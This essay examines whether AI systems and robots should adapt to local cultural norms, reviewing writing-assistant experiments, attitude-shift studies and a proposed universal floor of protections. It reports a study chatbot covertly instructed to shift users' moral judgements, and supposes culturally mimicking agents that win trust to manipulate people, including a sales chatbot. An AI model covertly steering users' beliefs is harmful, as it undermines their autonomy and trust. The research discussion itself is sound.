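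A robot that learns from people how much distance to keep can influence the norm it is measuring. If it always stays far away, people may get used to that and keep further from it themselves. Developers can limit this by also recording how people behave when no robot is present. Language models capture how a country's values compare with those of other countries more accurately than how those values change over time, so a prompt that names the country may bring out norms that people there have given up.

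### Testing with local people

An average can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall figure of 50%. Developers therefore need to check results for each group and, for a robot, each person's reaction as well.

A useful trial for a robot would randomly assign local people to one of three versions: one that starts from local data, one that starts from another country's data, and one that starts from a single guess used worldwide. All three would then learn from each person in the same way. The researchers would record whether people step back or refuse a touch, and ask them afterwards whether they minded the robot's behaviour, because the recordings alone may not show it.

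Such a trial needs more people than most robot studies have had. Suppose 35% of people are uncomfortable with the imported version and 20% with the local one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 135 people for each version. The whole CARESSES trial had 33. Researchers should also report first encounters separately from later ones. If the local version is better only in the first minute, a care home may not need local data on distance, but a delivery company still might.

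## Whether a system should follow local norms

A trial can show which version of a robot local people prefer, but not whether the robot ought to do what they prefer. Most diners may be content with a waiter who always serves the men first, for example, but that doesn't mean a robot should do the same. Whether a system should follow local norms depends partly on what happens to people when developers don't adapt it, and the best evidence on that comes from writing tools.

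### Writing with suggestions from elsewhere

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The model's first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for the food, and Christmas for the festival.

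The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike. A program could tell Indian from American writers 91% of the time without the suggestions and 84% of the time with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". The emails had little to do with food or festivals, so the suggestions probably changed the writers' style. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described worship and religious background, while those who used AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

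People's choice of subject changed much less. Three of the 24 Indians without AI chose Christmas, compared with five of the 36 with it. The share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, but in groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

It is less certain that the Indians were moving towards American norms. Any two groups that accept suggestions from the same model will write more alike, whatever its norms are. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing. The Indians moved towards the Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans towards the Indians by 0.12. The difference is small, and the tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they came from 118 people.

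The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, with no significant difference between the two. The paper also reports that Americans benefited more, but this is true only of the benefit from each accepted suggestion, because Indians accepted more of the suggestions they saw (25%, compared with 19%) for a similar time saving. Indians also edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts, though a gap of four percentage points in 260 texts could easily be due to chance.

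A later experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), tested mismatches in both directions. The researchers asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three difficult emails to a supervisor in their own language: one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. They then counted apologies, hedges and other signs of an indirect style.

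| Change per 100 words, compared with writing alone | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| American participants | −0.5 | +4.9 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts have more influence. Much of this follows automatically, however, because on average between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The emails therefore had roughly the draft's style, and the change was largest where that style was furthest from the participants' own. The more informative result is that people did so little to restore their usual style. The analysis covered only people who had opened both drafts (97% of the Japanese participants but 64% of the Americans), and nobody sent the emails. The researchers also picked the drafts for maximum contrast. The mismatch may be smaller in ordinary use, since the models wrote more indirectly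 when prompted in Japanese.

### How long the effects last

People can accept a suggestion without adopting the norm behind it, and neither experiment tested how people wrote afterwards without AI. Experiments on attitudes come closer to testing adoption. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

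*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, and others read a fixed text written by AI. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong discussed cases of wrongdoing with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their judgement.

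| Experiment | Last measurement | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | During the writing | Indian and American texts more alike |
| Sakai and colleagues | During the writing | Emails closer to the draft's style |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Survey after the writing | Attitudes closer to the assistant's side |
| Rahman and colleagues | Next task, without AI | Earlier shift towards personal over social values almost gone |
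| Teng and colleagues | 14 to 16 days later | Changed judgements still present |

Researchers followed only one effect for more than one session, and it came from a chatbot meant to persuade. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was harsh and for strictness when the rating was lenient. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Rahman and colleagues studied conversations more like ordinary use, and the effect of those conversations had faded by the next task.

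None of the three experiments on attitudes compared cultures, so they do not show that people in one society adopt another's norms from a model. Nobody appears to have followed users through months of daily use, when a lasting change would be most likely.

### The case for adapting

When a system and its users have different norms, either the developer must adapt the system or the users must adapt to it. The same few companies build most of the systems, so the same societies end up adapting each time. A mismatch can also do more harm in one direction than the other. Sakai and colleagues suggest that an email with too few apologies may seriously offend a Japanese superior, while an American who apologises too much risks little.

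Following local norms makes a system more pleasant and useful, at least when the norms harm nobody. People are more comfortable living with a robot that stands where they like it to stand, and a form letter in the right register saves its user from rewriting it. Respect also favours adapting, because people have reasons for their customs and a developer abroad is badly placed to overrule them. A system that refused to adapt would keep whatever norms its training data and developers gave it, so it would not be neutral.

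This reasoning works best for conventions such as which side of a corridor to walk on, and less well for norms that are changing. Sakai and colleagues value the diversity of communication styles, but also accept that cultures normally change through contact. A young Japanese employee may welcome a blunter draft. A tool that always restored the traditional style would impose the custom on that employee, and could keep doing so after most of the country had stopped following it.

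### Norms that are common and wrong

A norm is not right merely because most people follow it. Some tea stalls in India have kept separate cups for Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest. If a developer trained a serving robot on recordings from such a stall, behaviour cloning would reproduce the separate cups. Inverse reinforcement learning might do worse by inferring a penalty for Dalits sharing cups with other customers, which the robot could then extend to plates, benches and taps that were not in the recordings.

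A moral relativist, who thinks that "right" only means "approved by one's society", might say that the robot is behaving correctly. But on that view, anyone who campaigns against the cups is wrong by definition until their society comes to agree with them. The view also doesn't settle what is right for a Dalit customer who belongs to both a village that approves of the practice and a movement that condemns it. Relativists usually advise people to tolerate other societies' customs, but by their own reasoning this advice would apply only to people whose own society approves of tolerance.

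Machines could also make an unjust norm harder to change, because norms weaken partly through small breaches that a chain of robots with the same reward function would never make. A human stall owner, for example, may hand a friend the ordinary cup on a quiet afternoon.

Critics of adapting AI systems to local norms need a standard for deciding which norms are wrong, and that standard also comes from a particular culture. A developer who treats every unfamiliar custom as suspect will block harmless ones. An outsider may see oppression in a family's decision to keep a diagnosis from a dying parent, even if the neighbours think the children are treating their parent well.

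### Filters against learned prejudice

Oliveira and colleagues, who trained agents on the cooking game, acknowledge that a system which learns from a community could also learn its prejudices. They point out that children pick up racial bias by watching adults. They propose adding filters that monitor what the system learns from and what it does, and that block behaviour which "can be regarded as discriminatory" or which breaks the law or principles of the society where the system operates.

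This could work for the tea stall. India's constitution has banned untouchability since 1950, so a filter based on Indian law would reject the separate cups even where local people accept them. But suppose a hospital assistant learns from recordings to ask husbands for permission to treat their wives. In a country whose law gives husbands that power, a filter based on national law would allow this. A filter based on international human rights would block it, but would also impose a standard that the country's lawmakers had not adopted. The word "discriminatory" does not settle which standard to use, because supporters of the two standards disagree about what is discriminatory.

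Filtering also has practical problems. If a filter discards every recording with a separate cup, the robot may be left with almost no examples of serving Dalits. A filter on the robot's behaviour has to detect when the robot treats two groups differently, which is difficult if the recordings don't mention caste and the robot is responding to surnames or clothes. A developer could test for this by changing only the customer's name and checking whether the robot uses a different cup.

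People can also pick up what a system has learned. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) describes experiments in which participants chose traits for men and women with help from an AI recommender. Recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes amplified participants' own bias, while ones that challenged stereotypes reversed it. Anyone who considers a foreign model's influence on Indian essays an intrusion would also have to object when it challenges gender stereotypes in India, unless they think only some norms deserve protection.

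### A floor with local variation above it

Many people therefore favour a compromise in which certain protections apply everywhere and local norms govern the rest. OpenAI has adopted a version of this. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that the company's red lines, such as not enabling persecution or mass surveillance, apply to every deployment. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts".

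Someone has to decide which rules a system should follow in every country, whatever the local norms. OpenAI says it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but a company that makes this decision is already doing some of that.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, which does not require first proving which morality is true. He considers three ways to find them. The first is to look for principles that different moral traditions already share, each for its own reasons, with human rights as a candidate. The second is to use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

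These procedures can lead to different results for the tea stall. A village vote might keep the separate cups. People searching for shared principles might agree that everyone deserves respect but then dispute whether the cups are disrespectful. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be a Dalit, would have a strong reason to reject the separate cups.

The veil of ignorance also supports local variation. A person who did not know whether she would be Argentine or Romanian would not want robots to keep the same distance from people worldwide, since that distance would be wrong for her in at least one of the two lives. But nobody can really forget their upbringing, so people who value independence and people who value family duty may still choose differently behind the veil. Voting has a different problem, because the result depends on who takes part. In 2023, Anthropic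 had about 1,000 people propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and all of them were Americans.

### Testing the floor on touch and truth

Consent to touch is a fairly easy case. The minimum standard could be that a machine does not touch anyone who refuses, and that no relative can consent for an adult who is able to decide. Local norms would still determine how the machine asks and what counts as a yes. The standard would need an exception for emergencies, and people who cannot decide for themselves would need someone to speak for them.

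In some communities, men do not shake hands with women outside their family. A reception robot that learned from these men would offer its hand only to male visitors. Some women would find this insulting and others courteous, so a rule of equal treatment does not settle which view is right. The robot could avoid the problem by greeting everyone with a nod. It would then follow neither the local norm nor the developer's, which is sometimes the best option.

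Setting a minimum standard for telling patients the truth is harder. Requiring doctors' AI assistants to disclose every diagnosis would override the wishes of many patients as well as their families, since fewer than half of the Korean Americans in the Los Angeles survey wanted the patient to know about the cancer. A better rule would have the assistant ask patients in advance whether they want to know, as Blackhall and colleagues advise doctors to do, and never lie to a patient who asks directly.

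But suppose a father never said what he wanted, and now asks the assistant whether he has cancer. His children have asked it to say no. Under the floor, it must not lie. It could refer him to his doctor, but in a hospital where assistants normally reassure people, he may infer from this that he has cancer. The rule would then have defeated what his family sees as an act of love. Defenders of the floor can reply that the diagnosis is his and that he asked. That is a good reason, but it puts the individual's claim above the family's, which is what the two sides disagree about.

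### Who speaks for a place

Adapting to local norms requires that somebody can say what they are. Recording everyone's behaviour doesn't settle this, because it counts people who comply under pressure as supporters. Suppose 90% of the women in a village eat after the men, but 60% of all the women would rather not. A system that learned from recordings of meals would find a norm with 90% support. The women who object most may be the ones with the most to lose by showing it. Asking the women privately would help if they trusted the person asking.

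Governments have the clearest authority to speak for a country, but they also have their own interests in what they say. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. A brother of the country's president chairs OpenAI's partner, G42. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The global ChatGPT would remain available, with notices where Emirati law blocked an answer.

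OpenAI promises to keep the balance of facts unchanged in products it offers directly to consumers, but it is unclear whether that promise covers a version built for a government. Such a version could match how people in the country speak but reflect only the politics their rulers want. Most residents of the UAE are also foreign nationals, so even an accurate picture of Emirati norms would not describe most people living there.

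Immigrants show this problem most clearly. A woman may have left her country because of its rules about women. If an assistant infers where she was born and defers to her husband, it applies the norm she left to escape. Using the norms of her new country would suit her, but might offend her neighbour, who moved from the same town for work and kept its customs.

### Stereotypes and mimicry

The same example shows that adapting by nationality is risky even when the average is accurate, because the system will be wrong most often about the people who are least typical of their country. Agarwal and colleagues warn that treating India as a single culture may erase the smaller cultures within it. Sakai and colleagues list stereotyping and wrong inference among the dangers of automatic adaptation, but add that making users set their own preferences may burden them. Asking users seems worth the burden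 when a mistake would be insulting, but probably not when the system is choosing the length of an email greeting.

Users do not always want a system to resemble them, and speaking like a group can seem friendly to one community but like appropriation to another. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) had 498 speakers of African American English answer hard questions about short videos with suggestions from two assistants, one using their dialect and the other standard American English. Participants trusted and relied on the standard assistant more. Another 487 people, who used queer slang, compared the standard assistant with one that used their slang. They also relied more on the standard assistant, but they had no significant preference between the two and felt a stronger sense of company from the one that used slang.

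Successful mimicry may be more worrying. Oliveira and colleagues warn that someone could use a culturally adapted agent to copy people's identities and win their trust without their noticing, and could do so to huge numbers of people at once. They also note that adaptation could help products succeed commercially, so honest companies will have a reason to build it too. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of Black users of writing tools, points out that people may trust a tool more because it feels designed for them, even though its maker is no more accountable to them than before.

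*Not Like Us, Hunty* suggests that crude imitation can fail, but that gives people little protection against subtler imitation. Participants in Hong Kong rated a chatbot that was trying to change their minds as no less likeable or convincing than a neutral one.

One way to tell adaptation from manipulation is to ask whether the behaviour would still work if the system honestly explained the reason for it. A robot that keeps its distance because most visitors there prefer it can say so without making the behaviour less effective. If a sales chatbot told a customer that it was using his dialect to get him to buy more insurance, it would probably lose the sale.
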